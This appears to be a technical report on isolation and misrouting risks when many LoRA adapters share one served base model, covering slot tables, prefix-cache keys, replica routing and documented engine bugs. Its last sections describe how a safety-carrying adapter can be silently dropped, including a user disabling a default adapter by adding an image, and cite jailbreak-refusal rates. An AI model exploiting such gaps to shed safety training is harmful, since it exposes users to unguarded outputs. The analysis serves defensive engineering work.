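# Isolation and misrouting risks when many fine-tuned adapters share one served base model

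## How does one base model serve many adapters at once?

Multi-adapter serving runs many customised versions of a large language model from a single copy of its weights, called the base model. Each version combines the base model with an adapter, a small set of extra trained weights that changes how the model behaves. One adapter might make the model turn plain-language questions into database queries, while another might make it refuse dangerous requests. The operator loads the base model into the memory of a graphics processor (GPU) once, then applies the adapter named in each request. The customers, teams or projects that share the service are called tenants.

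Sharing one base model saves a great deal of hardware, but only software keeps the tenants apart. If every customised model ran on its own machine, a request that reached the right machine would get the right model. On a shared base, a chain of lookups produces a small integer that selects the adapter's extra weights on the GPU. A mistake in the chain can cause a request to run with another tenant's adapter (misrouting) or with no adapter.

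### The arithmetic of an adapter

The usual kind of adapter is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced at Microsoft. A language model consists mostly of large matrices of weights. At each of them the model takes a vector x, which represents one token (a word or a piece of one), and multiplies it by the matrix W. Ordinary fine-tuning changes every number in W. LoRA freezes W and trains two thin matrices beside it, A and B, whose product BA has the same shape as W. The output becomes

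h = Wx + BAx.

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where r is a small number called the rank. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a common size in models of around 7 billion parameters, has 16.8 million weights. A rank-16 adapter for it has 16 × 4,096 weights in each of A and B, for a total of 131,072, or 0.78% of the original.

Training starts with B at zero, so an untrained adapter leaves the base model unchanged. Hu and colleagues also multiply the adapter's term by a constant, α/r, which sets how strongly the adapter affects the output. An adapter therefore includes α as well as A and B, because the same matrices with a different α make a different model.

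For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues adapted only two of the attention matrices in each layer, at rank 4. This shrank the file for each customised model from 350 GB to 35 MB. A hundred customised models then take about 354 GB, including the shared base model, compared with 35 TB for a hundred full copies.

### Merged and unmerged serving

One of two ways to run an adapter is to merge it into the base model. The server computes W + BA once and stores the result in place of W, so the adapter adds no work per token. Hu and colleagues presented this as one of LoRA's main advantages. To change adapters, the server subtracts BA and adds the product of another adapter's matrices. But a merged matrix contains only one adapter, so, as Hu and colleagues noted, it is not straightforward to process inputs for different adapters together.

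That drawback is serious because servers rely on processing many requests together. In the prefill stage, a language model reads the whole prompt and generates the first new token. In the decode stage, it generates the rest, one token per step. A decode step for one request pushes a single vector through billions of weights and leaves most of the GPU's arithmetic units idle, so servers batch many requests into each step. *Punica* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2023) reports that going from 1 request to 32 raised the time of a decode step only from 11 to 13 milliseconds for short sequences, and from 17 to 34 for longer ones. But all requests in a batch must use the same W, so requests that need different merged weights can't share a step.

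Unmerged serving keeps W as it is and computes the adapter's part separately. The server multiplies the whole batch by W in one operation, then adds BAx to each row, using the A and B of that row's adapter. In the example above, computing BAx takes 131,072 multiplications per token, compared with 16.8 million for multiplying by W.

Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *S-LoRA*, compared the two approaches on a Llama model with 7 billion parameters and a single 80 GB GPU. With five adapters, merged copies in separate processes handled 2.04 requests per second, and their unmerged system handled 8.05. The merged copies ran out of memory at 100 adapters, while the unmerged system handled 7.61 requests per second with 2,000. They also tested keeping one merged model and swapping adapters between batches, as Hu and colleagues had suggested. This was faster than the unmerged method with one adapter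 but slower with more than two, because the GPU sat idle during the swaps.

So merging makes sense for one busy adapter and unmerged serving for many. No lookup at request time can change which adapter a permanently merged copy contains, which also matters when choosing between shared and separate deployments.

### From Punica and S-LoRA to today's engines

The two systems behind these measurements, Punica and S-LoRA, both appeared in late 2023, and nearly all later work builds on them. Punica's main contribution was a kernel (a small program that runs on the GPU) that applies different adapters to different rows of one batch. S-LoRA modified an early Punica kernel for decoding, and added support for adapters of different ranks in the same batch and a scheme for keeping thousands of adapters available to one GPU. Punica reported 12 times the throughput of existing servers, while adding 2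 milliseconds of latency per token. Those servers could only batch requests for the same adapter, so the figure shows the benefit of batching across adapters. It doesn't show how Punica would compare with a current engine.

S-LoRA and Punica are no longer maintained. Kliukovkin (2026), in *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?*, a November 2026 study of 62 such systems, found both repositories archived, with last changes in January 2024 for S-LoRA and May 2024 for Punica. Two widely used open-source engines, vLLM and SGLang, still use their ideas. vLLM's developers cite Punica as the basis for its GPU code, and SGLang's developers credit techniques from both systems. Both engines can add and remove adapters while running, and both can process requests for different adapters in one batch. llama.cpp, an engine popular on personal computers, accepts an adapter per request but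 does not batch requests whose adapters differ. In Kliukovkin's reading, the ideas that reached production are from the first generation, and most later designs that need specially trained adapters have stayed in research.

Among the 47 systems in the study whose papers state a number, the median main experiment used 20 adapters, and only four used 1,000 or more. Larger figures usually come from a separate run, often with random weights or copies of a few trained adapters. Kliukovkin took a census of 7,051 public LoRA adapters for seven base models and found a median rank of 16. For a base model of 8 billion parameters, the median adapter file was 160 MiB. It takes up roughly half that in GPU memory, where each number is usually stored in half as many bytes. Use was very uneven, with 1% of the adapters receiving 30% of the previous month's downloads and 10% receiving 51%.

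Download counts don't measure requests, however, and Kliukovkin found no public record of language-model traffic that shows which adapter each request used. The closest evidence comes from one production service with more than a thousand adapters for one model in one region, where the top five received over 70% of requests. If that pattern is typical, a few adapters stay in GPU memory almost permanently, while the great majority are repeatedly loaded and evicted.

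Hardly any of this research concerns safety between tenants. None of the 62 systems addresses performance isolation between tenants or the admission of untrusted adapters, and only one was designed with trust of any kind as a goal. Kliukovkin could not obtain three further papers in full, but their abstracts mention fairness, isolation or trusted execution.

### The path of one request

vLLM's *LoRA Adapters*, the engine's guide to the feature, uses an adapter named sql-lora as its example. A client selects it by writing sql-lora in the "model" field of the API call, the same field that would otherwise hold the name of the base model. SGLang and Ray, a framework for spreading such engines over many machines, expect the base model's name, a colon and then the adapter's name. In either form the choice of adapter is a piece of text in a field that also accepts the plain base model, and a request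 for the plain base model is perfectly valid.

The server then has to match that text to a set of weights. In vLLM, each adapter has a readable name, an integer ID that must be unique across the server, and a path to its files. If the name is new, an optional plugin can search a local directory, a storage bucket or the Hugging Face model-sharing site, and vLLM loads the first match. The operator can also replace the weights behind an existing name while the server runs, which is useful when training keeps producing new versions. Both kinds of runtime loading are off by default, and the guide warns against using them in production outside an isolated, fully trusted environment.

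A large service runs several replicas, each with its own copy of the base model, so a router has to choose one for each request. The procedure in Ray's *Multi-LoRA deployment* is typical. The router looks for a replica that already holds the adapter and is not overloaded. If every replica that holds it is overloaded, a less busy one loads the adapter too. If no replica holds it, the router chooses one by its usual load-balancing rule, and that replica loads the adapter. Several replicas can therefore hold their own copies of a popular adapter's files at the same time.

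The replica has to load the adapter into GPU memory. The engine reserves a fixed number of adapter slots there and keeps a larger number of adapters in the machine's ordinary memory. SGLang allows eight adapters per batch by default. In vLLM's source code, a table records which adapter ID occupies each slot. To activate an adapter, the engine finds the first free slot, writes the ID into the table and copies the A and B matrices for each layer into the slot's buffers. If all slots are full, it first evicts the least recently used adapter.

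The eviction function clears an adapter's entry in the table but leaves its matrices in GPU memory until a new adapter overwrites them. If the new adapter doesn't cover every layer the old one did, the code explicitly resets the slot for the uncovered layers. Without that reset, the new adapter would run with the old adapter's matrices in those layers. The source code is from an earlier release, but vLLM's current documentation still lists the same manager, which evicts the least recently used adapter and moves the selected one into a GPU buffer.

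Loading an adapter is fast enough to overlap with decoding for other requests. Chen and colleagues put the loading time for a whole adapter at about 2 milliseconds, compared with around 30 for a decode step. Punica starts the copy, keeps processing other requests, and adds the new request to the batch when the step ends. S-LoRA checks the waiting queue and fetches the adapters for the next batch in advance. It also stores adapters and the working state of conversations in one pool of equal-sized pages, so a page that held part of one tenant's adapter can later hold part of another tenant's conversation. SGLang lists this shared pool among the features it has yet to finish.

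Each token in the batch carries the index of the slot that holds its adapter. In vLLM, an index of −1 means that no adapter applies. Suppose slot 0 holds a billing adapter and slot 1 a legal one, and the batch contains one token for billing, two for legal and one for the plain base model. The indices are then 0, 1, 1 and −1. The engine multiplies all four tokens' rows by W together. A gather kernel, named for collecting the matrices each row needs from different places in memory, then applies the adapters in two steps. The "shrink" step multiplies each row by the A in its slot, which reduces thousands of numbers to r. The "expand" step multiplies the result by the B from the same slot and adds it to that row's output. The kernel adds nothing to the fourth row because its index is −1.

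Punica's version of the kernel, Segmented Gather Matrix-Vector Multiplication, groups the rows in a batch by adapter so it can read each adapter's weights once per group. The operation took 116 microseconds for 64 requests that each used a different adapter, compared with 40 when all 64 used the same one. Over a whole layer, the difference almost disappeared because the base model's arithmetic takes far longer. An operator can therefore mix tenants freely in one batch with very little slowdown.

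Punica works out the grouping once per pass through the model and reuses it in every layer, so a wrong index would be wrong in every layer. The kernel receives only integers and buffers, not adapter names, so it can't check whether an index points to the right adapter. If slot 1 holds the wrong matrices, the computation still finishes without an error and the client gets an ordinary-looking answer.

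### Cached state

To generate a token, the model uses information from all the earlier ones through a mechanism called attention, which needs a key vector and a value vector for each earlier token in each layer. Recomputing these vectors at every step would be very wasteful, so the server keeps them between steps in a KV cache. Prefill adds entries for the prompt, and each decode step adds an entry for one more token.

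Many requests begin with the same text, such as a long set of instructions or a document that several people ask about. A prefix cache lets a new request reuse the keys and values that an earlier request computed for the same opening. vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* describes the usual method. The engine divides the KV cache into blocks of a fixed number of tokens and stores each full block under a cache key, which is a hash, or short value, computed from the block's description. It then hashes the blocks of each new prompt and looks for matches. With blocks of four tokens, a 14-token prompt that shares its first ten tokens with an earlier one can reuse two blocks. The third block matches only in part, so the engine computes it from scratch.

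The hash's inputs determine which requests can share cached blocks. In vLLM, these inputs are the block's tokens, the previous block's hash, and extra values such as the adapter's ID. A request can also supply a cache salt, an arbitrary value that enters the first block's hash. Since each hash depends on the one before, the salt changes all of them, and only requests with the same salt can share blocks.

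The adapter's ID belongs in the hash because the text alone does not determine the keys and values. A layer computes a token's key by multiplying the incoming vector by one weight matrix, and its value by multiplying the same vector by another. An adapter that modifies either matrix changes the result. An adapter that modifies neither still changes its layer's output, which changes the keys and values in the next layer. In Kliukovkin's census, 75.4% of adapters modify all seven of the main matrices in each block of the model, including those for keys and values. For those adapters, the stored state differs from the first adapted layer onward. Kliukovkin's general rule is therefore that a KV cache computed under one adapter is invalid under another, although some newer systems deliberately relax this rule and reuse cached state across adapters.

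The vLLM documentation describes prefix caching as having almost no downside and leaving the model's outputs unchanged. The outputs stay the same as long as the cache key includes everything that affects the cached block's contents. If the key omits the adapter, or if two adapters share an ID, identical prompts sent to different adapters will match in the cache, and a request for one adapter will reuse state computed with the other.

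### What has to stay correct

For every request, a shared server must therefore apply the right weights, reuse only cached state that belongs with those weights, and control what each tenant can see or infer about the others. Applying the right weights requires the name, the ID, the slot table and the index on each token to agree. Reusing the right cached state depends on the cache key. The third requirement can fail even when every answer is correct, because a reply comes back sooner if its adapter is already in a slot or the prompt's opening text is already in the cache, and another tenant's earlier request may be the reason. vLLM offers the cache salt to stop an attacker from using such timing differences to work out what others have cached.

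## How can a request be served with the wrong adapter?

Misrouting can start wherever the service rewrites an adapter's name, chooses a replica, matches the name to an integer ID, or looks up a slot. Most of these mistakes would raise no error, because the wrong value still points to a real adapter.

There is little public evidence of requests being served with the wrong adapter. No confirmed case of one customer receiving text from another customer's adapter has been found in the issue trackers of vLLM, SGLang, TensorRT-LLM (NVIDIA's engine) or LoRAX (another open-source multi-adapter server). A complete search could still find one, because the trackers are large. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines*, found 1,200 closed bug reports for vLLM alone by December 2024. The two closest reports concern a wrong adapter mapping in vLLM and wrong output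 in a sister project of SGLang. Most of the other mechanisms are hypothetical, meaning that the code or documentation suggests they are possible but no confirmed instance is known.

### Wrong names and aliases

The simplest mistake is to send the wrong adapter name. If no loaded adapter has that name, the server can reject the request. This happened with AReaL, a system for training language models by reinforcement learning. According to a June 2026 code change on GitHub, AReaL's client code dropped the configured adapter name when it rebuilt the settings for each request. Every request therefore used the name "default_lora", while the trainer had loaded an adapter with a name such as "lora-gsm8k-v0". The server, SGLang, rejected all the requests with an error that the adapter had never been loaded, and the fix was to pass the configured name through to the request. If the server had loaded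 another adapter called "default_lora", the requests would presumably have succeeded with the wrong weights.

A request can also reach the wrong adapter if the client uses an alias that is mapped incorrectly, and the client doesn't see the mapping. The Gateway API Inference Extension, a Kubernetes project for routing requests to language models, lets administrators set rules for which model or adapter a request reaches. Its guide uses such rules to phase in a new version of a food-review adapter without changing client applications. If, hypothetically, a rule had the wrong target, food-review requests would go to another adapter, and the user would see a fluent answer from an adapter specialised for something else, with no error.

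A name can also refer to the wrong adapter because of how adapters are stored. In Ray, an adapter is named after its folder in the storage bucket, so anyone who can write to that folder controls what the name refers to. When several of vLLM's lookup plugins are installed, the engine loads the first match. In another hypothetical case, two storage locations each contain an adapter called "billing", and the order of the plugins determines which tenant's adapter is used.

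### New weights under an old name

Operators often replace an adapter and keep its name. An example in the SGLang guide unloads an adapter called lora0 and loads a different one under the same name. Clients need no update, but a conversation that spans the change gets its earlier replies from one adapter and its later replies from another, without an error. This is misrouting only if the client meant to select a particular version, which it can't specify by name alone.

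An adapter update can also have no effect. By default, vLLM loads an adapter's files only if the adapter's ID isn't already loaded. If a program calls the engine directly and points a loaded ID at corrected weights, vLLM keeps using the old weights unless the program sets load_inplace, which forces a reload.

The vLLM function that moves an adapter into a GPU slot does nothing if the adapter's ID already has one. If a reload only placed new weights in CPU memory, requests would continue to use the old copy on the GPU. Removing the old adapter first avoids this, because the engine's removal function frees the slot before discarding the adapter.

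Stale weights are a concern in reinforcement learning, where the server has to generate text with the latest version of an adapter. A code change on GitHub for Unsloth, a fine-tuning library, detects changed weights and switches the adapter request it gives to vLLM. A similar change to verl, another training system, makes SGLang refresh its adapter, and the description includes a 20-step run to check that generation uses the refreshed version. In these systems, a stale adapter spoils a team's own training run but doesn't affect other customers.

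### Integer IDs that collide or disagree

Inside the engine, vLLM identifies each adapter by its integer ID, not its name. According to vLLM's source code, the rule that each ID must be unique is "currently not enforced". The only check is that the ID is greater than zero.

Suppose a program gives ID 7 to both a billing adapter and a legal adapter, and the billing adapter loads first. When a request for the legal adapter arrives, the worker finds ID 7 already in memory. In vLLM 0.13, the worker then skips loading the legal adapter's files, marks ID 7 as recently used, activates it and reports that the adapter is loaded. The legal request therefore runs with the billing weights. The request includes the legal adapter's correct name and file path, but the worker doesn't compare either with what is in memory. No one has reported this collision from a real service, so it is an inference from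 the code.

Other parts of vLLM compare adapters by name and ignore the ID. The developers explain in a comment that this lets them recognise an adapter across engines, which suggests that they don't expect an ID to refer to the same adapter on two machines. In another hypothetical case, a router that sent only IDs to workers with independent numbering could select a billing adapter on one and a legal adapter on another. The same prompt would then get different kinds of answer depending on which worker received it, again without an error.

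SGLang guards against a similar disagreement over slots. In one configuration, several workers process separate batches for the attention part of the model but run each pass in step. The server does not allow background adapter loading in this configuration, because the workers might then assign different slots to the same adapter. It also requires the operator to pin every adapter to its slot, so none is evicted. A request to load an adapter goes to every worker and succeeds only if all of them load it. If some fail, the operator has to unload that name before trying again. An operator who breaks these rules gets an error at startup or at loading time, before any customer's request runs.

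### A reused slot and a stale mapping

A slot number identifies an adapter only while that adapter stays in the slot. For example, a GPU with two slots might serve three adapters, A, B and C (the letters name whole adapters, not the matrices inside one). At first, slot 0 holds A and slot 1 holds B. A request for C arrives when A is the least recently used, so the engine evicts A and loads C into slot 0. When a new request for A arrives, B is the least recently used, so the engine evicts B and loads A into slot 1.

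| Event | Slot 0 | Slot 1 | Correct slot for A | Slot for A in a stale mapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for A and B run | A | B | 0 | 0 |
| C arrives, A is evicted | C | B | none | 0 |
| A returns, B is evicted | C | A | 1 | 0 |

A correct engine labels each token of the new request with a 1, but an engine with a faulty mapping uses a 0, which was right two events earlier. If Δ stands for an adapter's whole contribution to a layer, the faulty engine computes Wx + Δ_C x instead of Wx + Δ_A x. The customer who asked for A gets an answer from C, and the server's records could show that A was loaded and active the whole time.

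vLLM's code shows how a request could be served with the wrong adapter, although no confirmed bug of this kind is known. Before each batch, the engine uses the slot table to translate the adapter IDs that the batch's tokens need into slot numbers. To save work, it skips this step when the list of IDs is the same as for the previous batch, but it doesn't check whether the slot table has changed since then.

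The shortcut is usually safe because a new adapter enters a slot when a batch needs it, and that batch's adapter list differs from the previous one. But the engine can pin an adapter, which moves it into a slot without running a batch. If pinning C evicted A, and the next batch needed the same adapters as the last one, the engine would load A again, possibly into a different slot, but keep the old slot numbers. It is unclear whether a running server can reach that state; other parts of the engine may prevent it.

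A test that sends one request at a time can easily miss such a fault. Suppose the tester requests adapters A, B, C and then A again, waiting for each answer. Each request needs a different adapter from the one before, so the engine translates the IDs again every time and all four answers are correct. If the server has more slots than the tester has adapters, it evicts nothing, so a test with three adapters may never reuse a slot at SGLang's default of eight. If a fault appears only when one adapter loads while another is generating text, a tester who waits for each answer never triggers it. To exercise this code, a test needs more adapters than slots, several requests in progress at once, and adapters that load between otherwise identical batches.

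Slot reuse can also leave part of the old adapter behind. The closest thing to an acknowledged case is in SGLang-JAX, a version of SGLang built on Google's JAX framework. SGLang's *[Feature] Support evict policy for LoRA* (2025) asks contributors to add eviction and to load the new weights into a newly created array of zeros, because overwriting the existing array directly "results in mistakes when calculating the lora output". It gives no version number, example or fuller explanation of the cause.

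Different ranks would be one plausible cause. An adapter's product BA is a sum of r terms, each of them a column of B times a row of A. If an old adapter of rank 16 occupied the buffers and a new one of rank 8 overwrites only the first eight columns and rows, the last eight terms still belong to the old adapter. If the engine multiplies the full buffers, the new tenant's request runs with

h = Wx + (8 new terms)x + (8 old terms)x.

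The output would blend two tenants' adapters and might be odd enough for someone to notice, but the server would return no error. Zeroing the buffers first removes the old terms. The request for an eviction policy was issue 494 in the project's tracker, dated November 27, 2025.

### The wrong row in a mixed batch

Even if every adapter is in the right slot, the indices attached to the tokens can be out of order. In the earlier batch of one billing token, two legal tokens and one base-model token, the correct indices are 0, 1, 1 and −1. If a bug rotated them by one place, they would become −1, 0, 1 and 1. The billing token would run with no adapter, the first legal token with the billing adapter, and the base-model token with the legal adapter. The second legal token would still happen to get the right adapter.

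Rotating the list changes nothing when the batch has a single token or when every token uses the same adapter. A load test with a thousand simultaneous requests for one adapter would therefore pass, and the error would appear only in a batch that mixes adapters.

The nearest reported case involves a different mix-up of rows. Clients can ask an engine how probable each token of their prompt was, for instance to score a text. These prompt log-probabilities need a calculation at every position in the prompt, while choosing the next token needs one only at the last position. In April 2025, pokerfaceSad, in *[Bug]: Wrong lora mapping during prompt logprobs computing*, reported that vLLM used the same adapter mapping for both calculations, so the mapping was too short for the prompt log-probabilities. In some cases the calculation fails because the matrices have incompatible shapes. But with a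 single request in progress, the software can stretch the mapping to fit and return incorrect probabilities without an error.

So a test with one request at a time would have triggered the silent form of this bug, but would have caught it only if it compared the probabilities with correct values. The report doesn't include an affected version. pokerfaceSad proposed a fix, pull request 16694, which sets a separate mapping for prompt log-probabilities. Someone replied that the problem is a known issue, but no named maintainer confirmed this. The report covers the probabilities vLLM returns for a prompt, not the text it generates, and includes no example of one tenant's adapter answering another tenant's request.

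### Old replicas and automatic routers

Because replicas hold separate copies of an adapter, an update can reach some but not others. Ray's guide describes when a replica discards its copy to make room, but doesn't mention any check for whether the files in storage have changed. Workers in Dynamo, NVIDIA's serving framework, also have a local directory for downloaded adapters and their own interface for loading and unloading them.

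Suppose an operator overwrites the billing adapter's folder with version 2 while one replica still has version 1 in memory. The router keeps sending billing requests to that replica because it already has an adapter with that name. When the replica becomes overloaded, the router sends some requests to a second replica, which downloads version 2. Customers would then see the adapter's behaviour change with the service's load. No component would report an error, since each replica is serving an adapter called "billing". The operator can avoid this by giving each version its own name.

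Spot checks can easily miss the old version. If a quarter of requests reach the old replica at random, there is a 42% chance that three test requests all reach replicas with the new version. A miss is even more likely because the router favours replicas that already hold the adapter, so a tester working at a quiet hour may reach the same replica every time.

Some services could also let software choose the adapter from the content of the prompt. Several of the 62 systems that Kliukovkin reviewed use a single model that routes among its own adapters. A router might pick a legal adapter for a question about a disputed invoice when the billing adapter would have been right. Every later lookup would correctly return the legal adapter, so the engine would raise no error, and the user would see an answer with the wrong emphasis or format. There is no known documented case in which such an error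 applied one tenant's adapter to another tenant's request. That could happen only if the router is allowed to choose adapters that the caller has no right to use.

### How common are bugs of these kinds?

Liu and colleagues provide the best available counts of bugs in inference engines, though these aren't specific to adapters. They sampled closed bug reports from llama.cpp, vLLM, DeepSpeed, MLC-LLM and TensorRT-LLM, discarded those that weren't faults in the engine and classified the remaining 929 by hand. Some had more than one cause, so there were 1,053 causes in total. Five of the 28 categories resemble the mechanisms of misrouting.

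| Cause | Cases | Share of all causes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misconfiguration | 105 | 10% | DeepSpeed failed to split a model across GPUs under certain settings |
| Concurrency | 39 | 3.7% | Workers in llama.cpp shared a variable that each should have had to itself |
| Wrong assignment | 15 | 1.4% | llama.cpp used the wrong index for a dimension of a tensor |
| Cache management | 11 | 1.0% | llama.cpp shifted entries in its KV cache incorrectly |
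| Job context | 3 | 0.3% | TensorRT-LLM failed on requests with and without sampling settings at the same time |

The concurrency and job-context examples are the closest parallels. In the first, state belonging to one worker affected another. In the second, the engine couldn't handle two kinds of request together, which is similar to a batch that mixes requests with and without an adapter. "Misconfiguration" in this study means that the engine mishandled a setting or a combination of settings. Liu and colleagues excluded operators' own mistakes, so the table doesn't show how often someone enters the wrong name or alias.

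People also report only the bugs they notice. Crashes made up 65% of the symptoms in the study and silent errors 1%. Another 102 bugs produced unexpected text, which reporters mostly recognised because it was garbled, meaningless, endlessly repeated or of an abnormal length. A misrouted request usually produces none of these signs. Comparing two setups that should agree could expose a wrong adapter, but only 17 of the 102 bugs involved a difference of that kind. The shortage of confirmed cases could therefore mean that misrouting is rare, or that customers don't recognise it when it happens.

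The adapter bugs reported elsewhere were easy to notice. According to a GitHub report, an adapter that failed to load in vLLM 0.4.2 made every request in progress fail, including those that used no adapter. TensorRT-LLM ran out of GPU memory after a few requests because it kept two copies of every adapter, one in a cache that evicted old entries and another in a list that only grew. The affected backend never read from the list, according to the description of the fix on GitHub, so the duplicates wasted memory without changing any output. The fix was to fill the list only when something needs it. GitHub issues for LoRAX from spring 2024 include a model that wouldn't stop generating and adapter loading that locked up the server.

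A bug found in one version of vLLM may be absent from the next. Kliukovkin found 25 research prototypes built on vLLM, using versions from 0.1.3 to 0.30. Over that span, the engine went from having no adapter support to its present design. Researchers studying these systems are also unlikely to discover misrouting by accident, because many of their experiments measure speed using adapters with random weights, and swapping two such adapters would not change the measured speed.

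## How can an adapter be dropped without an error, and what if it carried the safety training?

A misrouted request runs with another adapter's weights. In a silent drop, the request runs with no adapter, or with only part of one, and the server still returns an ordinary answer. The reply is usually fluent because the base model can answer most prompts without an adapter. A customer will probably notice if the model needed the dropped adapter to write valid database queries. But if the adapter taught the model to refuse dangerous requests, its absence may go unnoticed until someone makes one.

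### Requests that fall back to the base model

SGLang's adapter guide, *LoRA Serving*, includes a batch of two prompts, one with an adapter name and the other with the value None. The base model answers the second prompt, as intended. The server can't distinguish that prompt from a request that lost its adapter name through a client bug. In the AReaL bug, the client sent a wrong name and SGLang returned errors. If the client had sent no name, the base model would presumably have answered.

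When an adapter fails to load, vLLM's loading call returns an error message and SGLang's returns a failure status. vLLM also checks that a new adapter is valid before evicting an old one, and it raises an error if a batch needs more adapters than there are slots. In these cases the engines fail closed, meaning they refuse to continue without the adapter. A gateway in front of the engine could make the system fail open instead, by catching the error and retrying with the base model's name so that the customer gets an answer.

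vLLM's documentation describes one case in which adapters are dropped. Some models that accept audio or images need a particular adapter whenever a request contains that kind of input, and vLLM can apply it automatically. But vLLM allows only one adapter per prompt, so if a request contains both audio and an image, and each has its own default adapter, vLLM applies neither. On a server with both defaults, a user could therefore switch off the audio adapter by adding an image. This would be a safety problem only if one of the adapters carried safety training.

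In a vLLM forum thread, *Support for Deploying 4-bit Fine-Tuned Model with LoRA on vLLM*, an operator reported starting the server with an adapter called "default" but getting answers from the base model. The replies, apparently from an automated support bot, first suggested that the requests might not be naming the adapter. Later replies said that vLLM ignores adapters supplied this way when the base model is in a compressed format called bitsandbytes. The operator used that format, but the posted start-up command doesn't specify it, and the thread includes no example request. Nobody confirmed either explanation.

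### Layers that get no adapter

An adapter has a separate A and B for each matrix it modifies, so an engine can apply some pairs and miss others. vLLM's current code rejects several kinds of adapter that it can't fully apply, including those with bias terms, those that use the LoRA variant DoRA, and those that come with extra layers trained in full (the "modules_to_save" setting).

*vllm Inference is broken in SDG Downstream Agentic Pipeline*, a bug report about Red Hat's enterprise AI product, describes a data-generation pipeline that used its adapters in an unsupported way. Versions of vLLM before 0.7 ran the pipeline "without ever complaining", although the problem affected the adapters' accuracy as classifiers. From version 0.7, vLLM stopped with an error. One proposed fix was to empty the modules_to_save setting, which suggests that this setting triggered the error. The report doesn't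 explain how much of each adapter the older versions had applied.

Mismatched layer names can also cause part of an adapter to be dropped. When vLLM 0.12 loaded an adapter, it compared only the last part of each layer's name with a list of supported layers. An adapter for a text-only model might have weights for "model.layers.0.self_attn.q_proj", while a version of the model that also accepts images might put "language_model." in front of that name. The adapter still passes the check because its layer name ends in "q_proj". But when the engine activates the adapter, it looks up each layer by its full name. If it finds no weights, it resets the slot for that layer and moves on, as it does for any layer the adapter doesn't cover. If every name differed in this way, the adapter would load successfully but have no effect.

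This is an inference from the code, and vLLM's name-translation rules for some models could have prevented it. The current version can match text-only names to the longer ones, which should prevent this particular mismatch.

Operators can also leave out some of an adapter's layers on purpose. vLLM has an option that restricts adapters to certain layers to improve performance, and an example in its guide keeps only the attention output matrix, "o_proj". An adapter that modifies only the query and value matrices would have nothing left to apply. The guide doesn't specify whether the engine would reject such an adapter or load it without those layers.

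An adapter can also disappear partway through an answer. In *LoRazor*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) do this deliberately to save time. Their modified vLLM applies the adapter to the prompt and the first part of the answer, then lets the base model finish. They tested two models on maths, coding, medical and science tasks. Throughput rose up to 3.02-fold, partly because of a more efficient kernel, and accuracy fell by an average of 2.89% relative to using the adapter throughout.

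The loss in accuracy varied a lot by task. On medical questions with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, dropping the adapter after one decode step skipped 92% of its decoding work and lowered accuracy by only 0.63 percentage points. Losses were larger on maths and science questions. A quality test on a task with a small loss could therefore fail to detect that the adapter was absent for most of the answer. None of the four tasks measured refusals, which might be more or less sensitive to dropping the adapter. Some adapters, such as those in *Activated LoRA* (2025), stay off by design until a trigger sequence appears in the prompt.

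### The wrong strength or the wrong base model

Some adapters use a variant called rank-stabilised LoRA, in which the scaling factor s is α/√r instead of the usual α/r. vLLM calculates s from the adapter's settings file, using the usual formula unless the file specifies the variant. For an adapter with α = 32 and rank 16, the usual formula gives 2 and the variant gives 8. If a conversion tool lost the line that selects the variant, the adapter would run at a quarter of its intended strength. vLLM returns an error if α or the rank is missing, but it cannot detect a wrong value.

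The settings file normally names the base model too, but vLLM discards this entry when it reads the file. An adapter made for Llama 3 can therefore load onto Llama 3.1, whose matrices have the same shapes. *MinT* (2026) describes a stricter system, built to train and serve very large numbers of adapters. It admits an adapter only if its base model family, layers, rank and layout match the server's. Even this check might let a Llama 3 adapter load onto Llama 3.1 if both count as one family.

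A valid adapter that fully matches its base model can also have almost no effect if someone saves it before training has changed it much or exports the wrong checkpoint.

Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026), in *Audit Before You Merge*, checked how often public adapters have these last two problems. They searched Hugging Face for adapters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, and randomly sampled 40 from the results for each model. To pass, an adapter had to name exactly that base model in its settings and make a large enough change to the weights. They measured the change as the square root of the sum of the squared entries of sBA across all layers, and required it to exceed 1.0.

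Of the 80 adapters, 62 loaded and only 6 passed, all of them for Llama. Another 41 specified a different base model, including 26 of the 27 Mistral adapters that loaded, and 11 had near-zero weights. The paper doesn't explain why at least four other adapters loaded but did not pass.

The audit is better read as an estimate of what happens when someone picks an adapter from a search and loads it onto one specific base model without checking. The numbers don't show that most public adapters are broken because, as Aharon and colleagues point out, an adapter for Mistral v0.2 may work well on v0.2. Their sample also reflects how Hugging Face ranks search results. The near-zero group may include some weak adapters that do have an effect, since one of the adapters they accepted for their main experiments scored 1.07, just above the cut-off.

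A mismatched adapter can do a lot of damage and still look normal in a quick test. Aharon and colleagues merged four sound adapters into Llama 3.1, which then scored 61.5% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. When they added an adapter that was listed online for Llama 3.1 but made for Llama 3, the score fell to 38.1%. Yet on ten short prompts, the model with only this adapter chose the same next token as the base model 80% of the time, the same rate as with one of the sound adapters. Aharon and colleagues blame the mismatch, but it may not be the whole explanation, because they don't report how the adapter performs on Llama 3, and its weights were almost three times as large as those of the largest sound adapter.

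The table shows how vLLM handles the main faults. SGLang also requires adapters to fit the rank and layers set when the server starts.

| Fault | What vLLM does |
|---|---|
| Adapter files are missing or unreadable | Returns an error |
| Rank is above the server's limit | Returns an error |
| Adapter uses DoRA, bias terms or fully trained extra layers | Returns an error |
| Client sends the base model's name by mistake | Answers with the base model |
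| Request has two kinds of input, each with a default adapter | Applies neither adapter |
| Settings file has the wrong α | Accepts the adapter |
| Adapter is for another base model with the same shapes | Accepts the adapter |
| Weights are close to zero | Accepts the adapter |

### Where the safety training is

How a silent drop affects safety depends on where the safety training is. If it is in the base model, the base model's refusals still apply to a request that loses its billing adapter. Safety might even improve, because fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's defences, as *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found for one existing method.

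But some models refuse very little to begin with. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment with 99 jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around a model's safety training. Before any attack on the models themselves, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters refused 98–99% of the prompts and a Llama model with 3 billion refused 0–2%. An operator who expects the base model to be a safe fallback needs to test that model.

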